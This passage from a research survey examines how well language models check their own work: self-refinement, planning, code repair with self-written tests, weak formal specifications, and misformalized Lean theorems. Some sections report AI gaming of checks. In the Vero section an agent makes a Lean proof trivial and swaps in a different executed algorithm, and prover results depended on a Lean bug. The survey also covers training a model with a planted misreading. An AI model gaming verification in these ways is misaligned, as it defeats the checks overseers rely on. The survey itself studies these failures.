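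Some of the benchmark's gains look too large. The average first score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was 18.6%, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among its usual four options. Self-Refine then appeared to add 22 points. The scoring software may have failed to read many first answers. If so, a second response could score higher just by stating the same answer more clearly.

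Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separated real changes of answer from changes in whether the software could read the answer. In five small tests of two large models, revision seemed to raise scores by as much as 27.5 points, but the net effect of real changes was zero in all five. Models with 4 billion to 12 billion parameters also showed almost no real effect on most tasks. For capable models on such questions, self-correction may no longer do the harm that researchers found in 2023, but it may not help much either.

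Models without extended reasoning can still make their answers worse when they try to correct them. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science, five such models worsened 342 answers and improved 233. In 70% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had criticized an error that wasn't there.

Reasoning training doesn't guarantee good verdicts either. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) used questions about common misconceptions to test a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. When the model judged its own answers, it told right from wrong no better than chance. The probabilities it had assigned to those answers separated them somewhat better. But the experiment read each verdict from a single word, so the model couldn't reason before giving it.

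### Small and frontier models as proof checkers

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared two frontier models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with four smaller open ones. The models judged proofs of olympiad-level problems that human experts had already graded. Averaged over three prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The main weakness of the smaller models was accepting flawed proofs, which they did about 13 points more often than the frontier models. The smaller models either repeated the faulty reasoning or filled in a missing argument and credited the proof with it.

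The prompt mattered more than the model's size. A strict prompt that required step-by-step grading lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points because the model rejected many correct proofs. The same prompt brought the false acceptance rate close to zero for most models, but this tradeoff suits only a developer who can generate many attempts.

The researchers then searched for better prompts. Using twelve specialized prompts together, GPT-OSS-120B identified 137 of 140 known errors, while the strictest single prompt found only 108. For practical use, they built a panel of 12 checks that accepts a proof if at least eight approve it. On one set of proofs, the panel raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, above that of the frontier models. On another set, Qwen3.5-35B matched the frontier models when it used the panel.

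So part of the apparent limit of smaller models came from faulty instructions, as advocates of taught self-checking would expect. However, the search needed proofs with known verdicts, and the models were judging other models' work. Neither the panel nor the frontier models came close to rejecting every incorrect proof while still accepting most correct ones.

### Planning after GPT-4

The largest change since 2023 is in planning. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tests models on 360 new problems in eight domains. Its Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in a widely used earlier test. The models worked without tools, and VAL checked every plan. The researchers also replaced all the names with random strings, which makes no difference to a classical planner such as Scorpion Maidu, a winner of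 the 2023 planning competition. The table gives the number of problems solved.

| | All domains (of 360) | All domains, disguised | Blocksworld (of 45) | Blocksworld, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 29 | 29 |

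These results overturn the claims that language models cannot plan on their own and that disguising names must make a model fail almost completely. Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognized Blocksworld from its structure, so memory may have helped there. But in the four domains it never recognized, it solved 134 problems with disguised names and 141 with ordinary ones.

Some models still plan worse when the terms in a problem are renamed. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gradually renamed the terms that describe a Blocksworld state, and one model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. The model never declined to answer, so it gave no sign that it was failing more often.

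Users also can't infer from a problem's size whether a particular plan works. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro could collect and stack more than 100 specified blocks, while the classical planners tested could handle only about 25. But Gemini solved about 58% of the problems in that series, and as the problems grew, it began to fail on some and not others instead of producing gradually worse plans.

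VAL can check whether a plan is valid, usually with very little computation. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 problems. If each failure was a wrong plan, and an imperfect checker accepted 95% of the correct plans and 20% of the wrong ones, about 9% of the accepted plans would be wrong. To reduce that to 1%, the checker could accept only about 2% of the wrong plans.

Results from Corrêa and colleagues and from Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues show that GPT-4's scores for producing plans are out of date. Neither group tested self-critique, so we can't tell from their results how often a reasoning model approves its own faulty plans. Nor did they repeat the 2023 comparison between a self-critique loop and a loop with the plan validator VAL. Bohnet and colleagues reported the clearest gains from self-critique in planning in 2025, but those gains came mainly from Gemini 1.5 Pro.

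### An experiment that could settle it

The three views predict different results for the next models:

| View | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Only a sound verifier is reliable | Models will keep approving a substantial share of their own wrong plans, especially long plans and plans under unfamiliar rules |
| Self-checking can be taught | With suitable training or instructions, that share will approach zero, even in domains the training didn't cover |
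| A separate model should check | Models will keep missing their own mistakes, but equally able models from other families will catch many of them |

To tell these predictions apart, researchers could invent new planning domains and adjust the size of the problems until each model solves about half. Otherwise, a rise in planning accuracy could hide a change in checking ability. VAL would sort the plans into right and wrong. Each model would then judge its own plans in a fresh conversation, following a written procedure, and models of similar ability from other families would judge the same plans. Running the test before and after training the models to check their own work would show what the training added.

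The researchers should also run complete loops with equal computation, including one that uses it all on a single longer attempt. Otherwise, a gain from self-critique might come only from the extra computation.

The number of wrong plans in such a test also matters. If a model rejected all 300 wrong plans, its actual rate of accepting wrong plans could still be as high as about 1%. That might be good enough for a travel itinerary, but a system that makes thousands of plans a day would let some faulty ones through.

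## Code judged by tests and specifications the same model wrote

Unlike a plan, a program can be run, and the result is feedback that the model didn't write. If the code uses an undefined name, it crashes with an error message. A wrong output is harder to notice, because someone first has to decide what the output should be. A unit test pairs an input with an expected answer, so a failed test is evidence of a bug only if that answer is right, and a passed test covers only that input.

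### Repair with correct tests

Early research mostly gave the model correct tests. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, studied a loop with four steps:

1. The model writes one or more programs for a task.
2. The system runs them on the task's tests and stops if one passes.
3. For each failed program, the model reads the error message and explains what went wrong.
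4. The model writes repaired programs, and the system tests those.

Repair uses extra computation, so the fair comparison is with a model that uses the same amount to write fresh programs. Researchers made this comparison for Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on HumanEval and on APPS, a harder set of programming problems. Self-repair sometimes solved up to 10% more problems than fresh attempts, and sometimes no more. Starting with varied programs helped. When GPT-4 wrote ten programs for each APPS problem and repaired each once, it did 5% better than with 20 fresh programs, but when it wrote two and repaired each ten times, it did 3% worse than with 22 fresh ones.

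Poor explanations of the errors limited self-repair. When a stronger model explained their errors, Code Llama and GPT-3.5 did better at every budget by repairing programs than by sampling new ones. The researchers also recruited 16 people to explain the faults in 40 of GPT-4's failed programs. GPT-4's repairs passed the tests 33.3% of the time with its own explanations and 52.6% of the time with the human ones. The researchers judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations to be clearly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 that people wrote.

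Newer models repair their code more successfully. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) tested seven models from 2024 and 2025. Up to four repairs raised their HumanEval scores by 4.9 to 17.1 points over a single attempt. The paper also compared self-repair with five fresh attempts for four of the models. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | Self-repair | Fresh attempts |
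|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8 | 79.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6 | 86.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7 | 92.7 |

Self-repair also used 11% to 54% fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). But the differences in score are small. In another experiment in the paper, Llama 3.3 70B's first-attempt score varied between 81.1% and 84.1% from one session to the next, and that 3-point range is larger than the model's gain from repair over fresh attempts. The models repaired about 77% of undefined-name errors but only about 45% of failures where the program ran but gave a wrong answer.

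Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, measured how much feedback helps beyond giving the model another try. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder had up to eight retries on MBPP+, a set of short Python tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| What the model saw before a retry | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| (No retries) | 56.6 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
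| Only the task | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Its failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Its failed program and the test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| The same, with a request to diagnose the fault first | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

For the smallest model, the test output seems to add 12.2 points compared with no retries, but it lowers the score by 6.1 points compared with fresh attempts. When the models saw their failed program, 33% to 68% of their retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. At 7 billion parameters, the scores were too close to tell which condition was better. Arimbur's results for larger models fit this trend, since a better first attempt is a better starting point for a repair. Neither paper tested the strongest models of late 2026, so it is still unclear whether repair beats fresh attempts for them.

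All three papers also used a benchmark's own tests to decide when to stop, which makes those tests a kind of oracle label.

### One misreading in both the code and the test

A developer who asks for a new function often has no tests for it, so the model writes them too. Suppose the request is to count the prices that are at most a given limit, and the model reads "at most" as "less than":

```
def count_within(prices, limit):
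    return sum(1 for p in prices if p < limit)

assert count_within([10, 20, 30], 20) == 1
```

The right answer is 2, because 20 is at most 20. The function returns 1, and the test passes because its expected value is also 1. A correct function, with `<=` in place of `<`, would fail this test, and a repair loop would then prompt the model to change correct code. A test on the list [10, 30] wouldn't expose the mistake, because both versions would pass.

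Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, trained a small Qwen model to make this misreading. They then had it write its own tasks and programs, and trained it further on those of its solutions that matched the programs' output. In the first round of one run, the programs' output showed the misreading in all 431 tasks they could check. After three rounds, the model counted correctly at most 3% of the time when the limit was in the list. When the programs came from a copy of the model without the planted error, the model being trained counted correctly 23% to 58% of the time.

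The failure was almost certain, because the researchers had taught the model to write the faulty code. The improvement is probably close to the best case, because they knew the other copy didn't share the error, and developers rarely know that about a second model.

The correction also introduced a new mistake. When the limit was not in the list, the retrained model increasingly counted a price just above it as well, and after three rounds 18% to 38% of its answers to such problems were too high. The original misreading gives the right answer in these cases. The models with the planted error had written only four tasks of this kind out of 10,924, so their own tasks could hardly have revealed the new mistake. Self-written tests can therefore leave out the cases the code gets wrong, even when every expected answer is right.

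### How often self-written tests give the wrong verdict

In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) had four models write ten tests for each problem and then repair their programs using the results. On HumanEval, 89.8% of the expected answers in GPT-4o's tests were correct, but only 97 of the 164 problems had no wrong answers in their tests. A correct program fails a test that expects a wrong answer, and the other 67 problems each had at least one such test. GPT-4o had solved 151 of the problems on its first attempt, so even if all 13 of its wrong programs had faulty tests, at least 54 correct programs did too. Most of the programs that these tests rejected must therefore have been correct.

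Repairing code with feedback from self-written tests can make it worse. On a version of HumanEval with stricter scoring, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 89.0% of the problems before repair. After two rounds of detailed feedback, it solved 94.5% when the feedback came from correct tests, but only 79.3% when it came from tests the model had written. On harder competition problems, where more of the programs rejected by self-written tests really were wrong, GPT-4o improved from 46.0% to 49.1% when it was told only that its program had failed.

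Models also write worse tests when they have already seen faulty code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs from five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They asked for tests either in the conversation that contained the faulty program or in a new one that contained only the task. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Tests written in the original conversation detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written in a new one.

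When the models had the code, adding the task description raised the detection rate by only 1.9 points, so they evidently relied on the code to decide what it should do. Asking them to reason step by step didn't solve the problem, and neither the number of tests nor the share of the code they ran explained the difference. The detection rates are low partly because the researchers selected hard-to-find faults. But the comparison supports the simple precaution of having the model write its tests in a fresh conversation before it writes any code.

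*SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error for current coding agents. The agents wrote tests for 619 reported problems in real software. The researchers ran these tests on 82,579 patches (proposed code changes) from many models, using each benchmark's official tests to label the patches right or wrong. The last column applies the formula for accepted outputs to a builder that is right 40% of the time, and assumes that every wrong patch the tests didn't reject gets through.

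| Model that wrote the tests | Wrong patches rejected (%) | Right patches accepted (%) | Accuracy of accepted patches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 88.6 | 50.2 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9 | 66.8 | 76 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7 | 62.2 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1 | 76.5 | 66 |

Tests written by AI agents are useful for filtering patches, but they reject a quarter to a half of the correct ones. GPT-5.6-sol did best, but its tests both reproduced the reported problem and classified every patch correctly for only 9.2% of the problems.

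Some of the errors are disagreements about what the request meant. One problem concerned a web server that failed to start when a setting listed several network addresses. GPT-5.6-sol's test ignored the order of the addresses, although the official tests checked it. It also required an error when the setting was empty, which the official tests did not require. The problem report mentioned neither point.

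*SWEPatchTest* covers patches from many sources, so it doesn't show how well an agent's tests work on that agent's own patch. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) gives more direct evidence. It reports that agents wrote most of their tests after the fix. When the researchers put 1,962 small artificial bugs into the repaired code, the agents' tests caught 68.1% of them and the benchmark's tests caught 77.1%. The agents' tests also caught 22.7% of the bugs that the benchmark's tests missed.

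This is a good result for self-written tests, but artificial bugs resemble slips more than misreadings. If someone changed `<` to `>=` in the price function, the function would return 2 and the test would fail, but the same test passes when the function contains only the original mistake.

Once a model's tests pass, more testing may add little. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) found that the open model Qwen3.6-27B ran an average of 18 more commands after its tests first passed, many of them further tests. In one of the two agent systems they studied, 80% to 87% of these runs ended with the model submitting the patch it already had. For another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more patches than they repaired.

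### Proved code with a weak specification

A proof covers every input, but a weak specification can still let wrong code through, as it did with the absolute value. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, which presents a tool for finding such mismatches, give the example of a request to sort a list. In Dafny, a model might write:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
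{
  b := [];
}
```

The `ensures` line requires the output b to be in increasing order. The method ignores its input and returns an empty list, which has no two items out of order, so it meets the specification. The missing requirement is that b contain the same items as a, each the same number of times:

```
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

Both lines are necessary. With only the second, the method could return the list unsorted.

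CloverBench, a collection of 62 textbook programs in Dafny, includes faulty variants for testing whether a checker detects this kind of mismatch. Amster and colleagues used 182 of these variants, all of which pass Dafny's verifier. In 62, the English description no longer matches the code and the contract (Dafny's term for a method's specification). In 60, the contract is wrong, and in the other 60, both the contract and the code are wrong. For example, one method should remove the first item of an array, but its contract describes removing the last.

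The faulty variants in CloverBench were required to pass, so the figure of 182 out of 182 confirms only that Dafny can't detect a misformalization. It doesn't measure how often models write bad specifications. If one model writes the contract and the code, it can make the same mistake in both, as in the price example, and then prove that they agree.

### Proving that a specification is wrong

Some faulty specifications can be detected because no correct program could meet them. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 43 software projects in Lean with 2,705 specifications. AI agents translated the projects and drafted specifications, and people reviewed them. The agents being tested must write proofs, and in one mode they must also write the code.

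Each specification is a statement S(x) about any possible implementation x, instead of one particular program. An agent can therefore also submit a proof that the benchmark itself is at fault, in one of three ways:

- **The reference code breaks a specification.** One specification stated that combining two strings of bits preserves the length of the first. The reference code shortens the result if the second string is shorter.
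- **No implementation can satisfy a specification.** That is, there is no x for which S(x) holds. Some specifications about ordered keys allowed any rule for comparing two keys, including one that gives the same answer for every pair.
- **Several specifications conflict.** Each can hold alone, but no x satisfies them all. In code for reading Base64, a way of writing data as text, one specification required special treatment of the character "=", while another required the code to reject a range of characters that included it.

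Lean checks these proofs like any others, and people then decide what to change. During development, the audit exposed 38 faulty specifications in nine of the projects. Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 of them and OpenAI's Codex agent found 30. Both found the same 25, so using a second auditor added only a few. The first attempt to repair four of the specifications was wrong for extremely long strings of bits, and the second auditor rejected it.

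The audit can detect a specification that requires too much or contradicts another, but not one that requires too little. The weak sorting contract would pass every part of the audit, because both a normal sorting program and one that returns an empty list satisfy the contract. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the audit can't establish that specifications are correct or complete, so they also reviewed every one by hand.

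Even the reviewed specifications allowed impractical programs. One project solves the assignment problem, for example matching workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. Its reference code uses an efficient method that is hard to reason about. Three of the four agent configurations instead wrote a program that tries every possible matching, and proved that it met all 19 specifications. The program gives the right answers, but no specification limited its running time, and with 20 workers it would have to try about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ matchings.

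In another project, for finding shortest paths, an agent defined the function as whatever answer satisfied the specification, which made the proofs trivial. It then used a Lean feature to run an ordinary path-finding algorithm instead, so the proof Lean checked was valid but applied to a definition that the computer never ran. The results matched those of the reference code on 20,440 generated networks, so testing would not have exposed the substitution. The benchmark now rejects any submission that uses this feature in its code.

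## Correct proofs of the wrong mathematical statement

When a model writes both a theorem and its proof, it can correctly prove the wrong theorem, just as code can meet a specification that is too weak. Lean's kernel rules out only faulty proofs. According to *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026), which describes a Lean proof of a famous theorem about three-dimensional shapes, people still have to read the statement, but not a proof that has passed the kernel.

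Lean's guarantee that a proof is correct holds only if the kernel checks the proof and the proof uses no extra axioms, which are assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. If a file contains the theorem itself as an axiom, a one-line proof can cite it. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in versions of Lean before 4.20.0 that let a search command report success when no complete proof had passed the kernel. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean, depended on this bug.

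The Poincaré project guards against such failures with a tool called Comparator, which checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms and that its formal statement matches the project's reference statement. The project also runs a second, independent kernel. But Comparator doesn't check the reference statement against the informal theorem, so if the reference is a misformalization, a valid proof of it passes all these checks.

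### How a statement goes wrong

Leaving out an assumption usually makes a theorem too broad. One problem in FATE-X, a benchmark of 100 advanced algebra problems, is to prove that an irreducible polynomial with whole-number coefficients has, on average, one root modulo a prime. The Lean version left out the condition that the polynomial not be constant. The constant 2 then counts as an irreducible polynomial, but it has no roots, so the formal statement is false.

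A formal theorem is too weak if it leaves out one of the original problem's conclusions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a problem that asks the solver to prove an inequality and find when its two sides are equal. The Lean version contains only the inequality, so a model can get full credit without finding the equality cases.

A formalization can also change the domain of a variable. If a problem is about positive integers and the formal version uses Lean's natural numbers, the claim must hold for zero too. Lean's natural numbers also have no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero. This makes 2 − 3 equal to 0, and "a − b is at least 0" true for every a and b.

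A theorem whose assumptions contradict each other is true whatever it concludes. For example, any claim about numbers that are both greater than 5 and less than 3 is true, because there are no such numbers. An early problem in CombiBench, a combinatorics benchmark, assumed that no number below N was a period of a certain sequence. Under the formal definition, it was easy to prove in Lean that some number below N was a period. No sequence met the assumptions, so a proof only had to show the contradiction.

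Other errors come from the conventions of the language. Problem B3 of the 2017 Putnam competition concerns an infinite sum f(x) = c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² + …, in which every coefficient is 0 or 1. The task is to prove that if f(2/3) = 3/2, then f(1/2) is irrational. The version in *PutnamBench* (2024), a collection of Putnam problems in formal languages, ended with this line:

```
f (2/3) = 3/2 → Irrational (f 1/2)
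```

Lean applies a function before it divides, so `f 1/2` means f(1)/2 instead of the intended f(1/2), and the resulting statement is false. A finite sum of powers of 2/3 is a fraction whose denominator is a power of 3, so it can't equal 3/2. Infinitely many of the coefficients must therefore be 1, which makes f(1) a sum of infinitely many ones. In ordinary mathematics that sum has no finite value, but a Lean function must return something for every input, and Mathlib gives such a sum the value 0. So f(1)/2 is 0, which is rational. Writing `f (1/2)` fixes the statement.

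*MAESTRO* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) reports that its theorem-proving system exposed this error by proving the misformalized statement false. This works only when such a statement is false.

### How often translations change the meaning

To measure unfaithfulness of every kind, *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) used 227 statements from four university textbooks on algebra, topology, and real and complex analysis. Eight systems translated the statements into Lean without proving them. There was no answer key, because a statement can have several faithful translations. The researchers accepted a translation if it compiled, meaning that Lean could process it without errors, and if GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rated its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10.

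The most successful system was an agent based on GPT-5.2. It could search Mathlib and the web, get a draft from a specialized model, and read Lean's error messages. Of its 227 translations, 198 compiled (87.2%), but the two judges accepted only 131 (57.7%).

People then checked the judges in three audits:

| What people reviewed | Reviewers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample of 70 translations by the agent that both judges had accepted | One expert | 67 were faithful |
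| All 67 translations by the agent that compiled but did not satisfy both judges | Three people, by majority | 54 were unfaithful and 13 were faithful |
| 59 translations by Aristotle, another system | Three people, by majority | The automatic verdict was right on 54 |

The 54 confirmed errors are 23.8% of the 227 statements, so they account for 23.8 percentage points of the 29.5-point gap between the agent's compilation rate and its acceptance rate. The other 5.7 points come from faithful translations that the judges wrongly rejected.

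The first two audits also give a rough estimate of the judges' error rates. If 3 in every 70 accepted translations were wrong, about 138 of the agent's translations were faithful, or 61% of the statements. The judges accepted about 9% of the unfaithful translations and rejected about 9% of the faithful ones. About 70% of the translations that compiled were faithful, compared with about 96% of those the judges also accepted.

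The human verdicts have weaknesses too. Two of the four reviewers co-wrote the paper, and pairs of reviewers agreed on only 76% to 91% of Aristotle's translations. Later checks in Lean showed that the human majority had accepted at least three unfaithful ones.

One of the agent's confirmed errors was easy for reviewers to miss. The exercise is to prove that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it contains the product of any two members and the inverse of each member. A mathematician would assume that every matrix in the set has an inverse, but Mathlib defines the "inverse" of a matrix without one as 0. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the agent's version but doesn't contain the identity. Gemini and one human reviewer gave this translation 10 out of 10, while the other two reviewers gave it 5 and 2.

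Another error effectively removed a condition in a way that is easy to miss. The original theorem gives two conditions for an analytic function g to have a logarithm, meaning that g can be written as e to the power of another analytic function. First, g must never be zero. Second, g must turn every loop in its domain into a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The agent's version of the second condition requires only that for every loop there is some other loop that can shrink to a point. A loop that never leaves its starting point always meets this requirement, so the condition excludes no functions. The formal theorem therefore implies that every analytic function that is never zero has a logarithm, which is false for g(z) = z on the plane without zero.

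GPT-5.2 both built the translations and served as one of the judges, so these results also test self-checking. In separate conversations, it rejected 64 of its own agent's translations that had compiled, and the human majority confirmed 53 of these as errors. Gemini was more lenient and rejected almost none of the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, so the second judge added little. A model can evidently catch many of its own misformalizations when it reads the finished statement next to the original.

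### Why compiler feedback can change the meaning

Zhang and colleagues also ran the agent with every combination of its three tools. The table gives the number of translations out of 227 for four of the eight combinations.

| Tools | Compiled | Accepted | Compiled but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 45 | 9 |
| Lean's error messages | 203 | 127 | 76 |
| Error messages and search | 189 | 132 | 57 |
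| Error messages, search and drafts | 198 | 131 | 67 |

Averaged over all combinations, error messages raised the compilation rate by 49.3 percentage points. Translations that the judges accepted accounted for 27.2 of those points, and translations they rejected accounted for the other 22.1.

Lean returns an error message when it can't process the text, perhaps because a name doesn't exist or an object has the wrong type. The model can respond by expressing the condition correctly or by replacing it with something simpler, and Lean accepts both. A faithful version of the logarithm theorem has to construct the image of each loop, which requires proofs that g is continuous and never zero on the loop. A version that only asserts that some loop exists needs neither proof, so it is easier to compile.

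The agent's design made this worse, because its run ended as soon as a translation compiled. The prompt included an instruction to check the meaning before finishing, but nothing enforced that instruction.

Feedback was still the most useful of the three tools. When the researchers added it to the version without tools, the judges accepted 90 translations they hadn't accepted before and rejected only eight they had previously accepted. So feedback seldom ruined a good translation. More often, it replaced an error that Lean would have reported with one that only a careful reader would notice.

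When the agent already had error messages, adding search reduced the number of translations that compiled but were rejected, from 76 to 57. With search, the agent could look up what a Mathlib term meant instead of trying variations until one compiled.

Long runs were the least reliable. Among all the runs with error messages, the judges accepted 83% of translations that took one or two steps, but only 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24. A long run is therefore a useful warning sign, but this doesn't prove that repeated repair distorts the meaning, since difficult statements take more steps and some long runs never produced anything that compiled.

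### When most rejections are the judge's mistakes

The same paper tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, without tools and with one attempt per statement. Their translations compiled 94.3% and 96.0% of the time, respectively, more often than those of the GPT-5.2 agent with all its tools. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83.3% of the statements for each model. It had accepted only 20.7% when it translated the statements itself in one attempt.

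That left 54 translations that compiled but GPT-5.2 rejected. To find out why, Claude Opus 5.5 examined each one with access to Lean, and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed its conclusions. On 69 rejected translations that people had already labeled, this procedure found 47 of the 57 real errors and cleared 8 of the 12 faithful translations. Of 145 rejected translations from the seven older one-attempt systems, it classified 132 as translation errors.

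For the two newer models, it classified only 4 of the 54 as translation errors. It attributed 32 to misjudgment by GPT-5.2, 11 to defects in the textbook statements, and 7 to one or both of these causes. The judge's mistakes therefore account for most of the apparent gap between how often the newer models' formalizations compiled and how often they were faithful.

Some of this evidence doesn't depend on any model's opinion. In ten cases GPT-5.2 had rejected one model's translation and accepted an essentially identical one from the other model, and Lean proved the two equivalent in nine of them. One pair was identical word for word, but GPT-5.2 had graded the two copies 10 and 2. In another rejection, GPT-5.2 objected that a product of two swaps was the inverse of the intended permutation, but Lean confirmed that it was the intended one. Collecting five more verdicts on each translation didn't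 solve the problem. Of the 50 wrongly or doubtfully rejected translations, 37 stayed rejected, and for each of two of the four translations with real errors, most of the new verdicts were to accept it.

GPT-5.2 didn't have to become a worse judge for this to happen. Suppose a judge has a false acceptance rate and a false rejection rate of 10% each, and assesses 1,000 translations:

| | Older system | Newer system |
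|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful translations | 300 | 10 |
| Unfaithful translations rejected | 270 | 9 |
| Faithful translations rejected | 70 | 99 |
| Share of rejections that are real errors | 79% | 8% |

As the builder improves, there are fewer errors to find and more faithful translations for the judge to reject by mistake. A judge that was accurate enough to measure the error rate of one generation of models can therefore greatly overestimate that of the next. If a repair loop acts on such a judge's verdicts, most of the statements it changes will already have been right.

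The figure of 4 in 54 is not the newer models' full error rate, because nobody reviewed the 189 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted from each model. Stronger builders also tend to make errors that are harder to see. Claude Opus 5.5 helped review its own translations, and the procedure had missed about one in six known errors. The textbooks are public, so both models may have seen the statements during training. Still, the result means that the 23.8 points of confirmed errors from the GPT-5.2 agent can't be treated as typical of current models.

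The textbooks also contained mistakes. The researchers flagged 18 of the 227 statements as false, undefined or missing context. One statement is that two continuous functions from X to Y are equal if they agree on a dense subset and X is Hausdorff, meaning that any two points can be separated. The theorem needs Y to be Hausdorff instead. A translator can copy this mistake or repair it, and either might count as faithful, depending on whether the user wants the statement as written or the theorem the author intended. GPT-5.2 graded such cases inconsistently. On three other false statements it rejected Opus 5.5's repairs and gave GPT-6 Astra's literal translations 10 out of 10, and on a fourth it did the reverse.

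### Errors in collections that people maintain

People also write unfaithful statements. FormalConjectures is a public collection of research problems in Lean, most of them unsolved. By 2 October 2026, it contained 3,604 statements, and its maintainers had merged 511 corrections of misformalizations, according to *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026). That is about one correction for every seven statements, although some statements may have needed several.

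Provers have found some of these errors by accident. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran a theorem-proving system on 236 open problems from the collection. The system settled eight of them, but it also found short disproofs of statements that didn't match the intended conjecture. One of these statements was a version of the Poincaré conjecture that lacked an assumption. Mathematicians have already proved the Poincaré conjecture, so a quick disproof is an obvious sign that the statement is wrong, but people could mistake a disproof of a misstated open conjecture for a discovery.

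Careful review reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. Browning and colleagues spent ten months writing Lean statements of the main results of 50 papers from a leading mathematics journal. They reviewed each statement by hand, and audits by AI models then revealed mistakes in 11 of the 50. In seven more cases the paper itself had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. One theorem, for example, omitted the assumption that a certain quantity is at least 2. If the quantity is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the stated inequality fails.

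These 50 statements were among the easier ones to formalize. Of the 207 papers the team considered, only 40 had a main result that could be stated directly in Lean with definitions already in Mathlib. The others require new definitions, and an error in one of them can change the meaning of a theorem even when the theorem's own text looks right.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues used automatic tools to check five older benchmarks and their later versions, about 10,000 problems in all. The tools raised 4,833 findings, but most were warnings, such as a division with no guarantee that the divisor isn't zero. For 398 of the findings, Lean certified a defect, such as a counterexample or contradictory assumptions. The totals count some problems repeatedly because the versions overlap, so they aren't error rates.

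Li and colleagues offer firmer evidence on newer benchmarks. Their system, MAESTRO, uses one model to coordinate others that work on different parts of a proof. When a target looks false, the system tries to prove its negation or construct a counterexample. It reports a target as disproved only if Lean accepts the disproof of the original statement. The table shows the 22 targets that it disproved.

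| Benchmark | Targets | Disproved | Faulty formal text | Faulty original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench | 672 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Lean-IMO-Bench (olympiad problems) | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| arXivLean, June 2026 (recent research) | 48 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| FATE-X (advanced algebra) | 100 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| NTP4VC (conditions for program correctness) | 600 | 11 | 9 | 2 |

In six of the 22 cases, the Lean text accurately expressed a claim that was itself wrong. Two of those six came from programs written with deliberate errors to demonstrate how a tool finds counterexamples.

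The other 16 were misformalizations, and some came from very small mistakes. In the second faulty Putnam problem, the intended claim is that five points on a circle have the greatest total distance between them exactly when they form a regular pentagon. The Lean version described a regular pentagon as five points that can be visited in five equal steps. An equilateral triangle with two corners counted twice also fits that description, but it doesn't give the greatest total. One of the research problems involved the kth power of a matrix, but the Lean version raised each entry to the power k instead.

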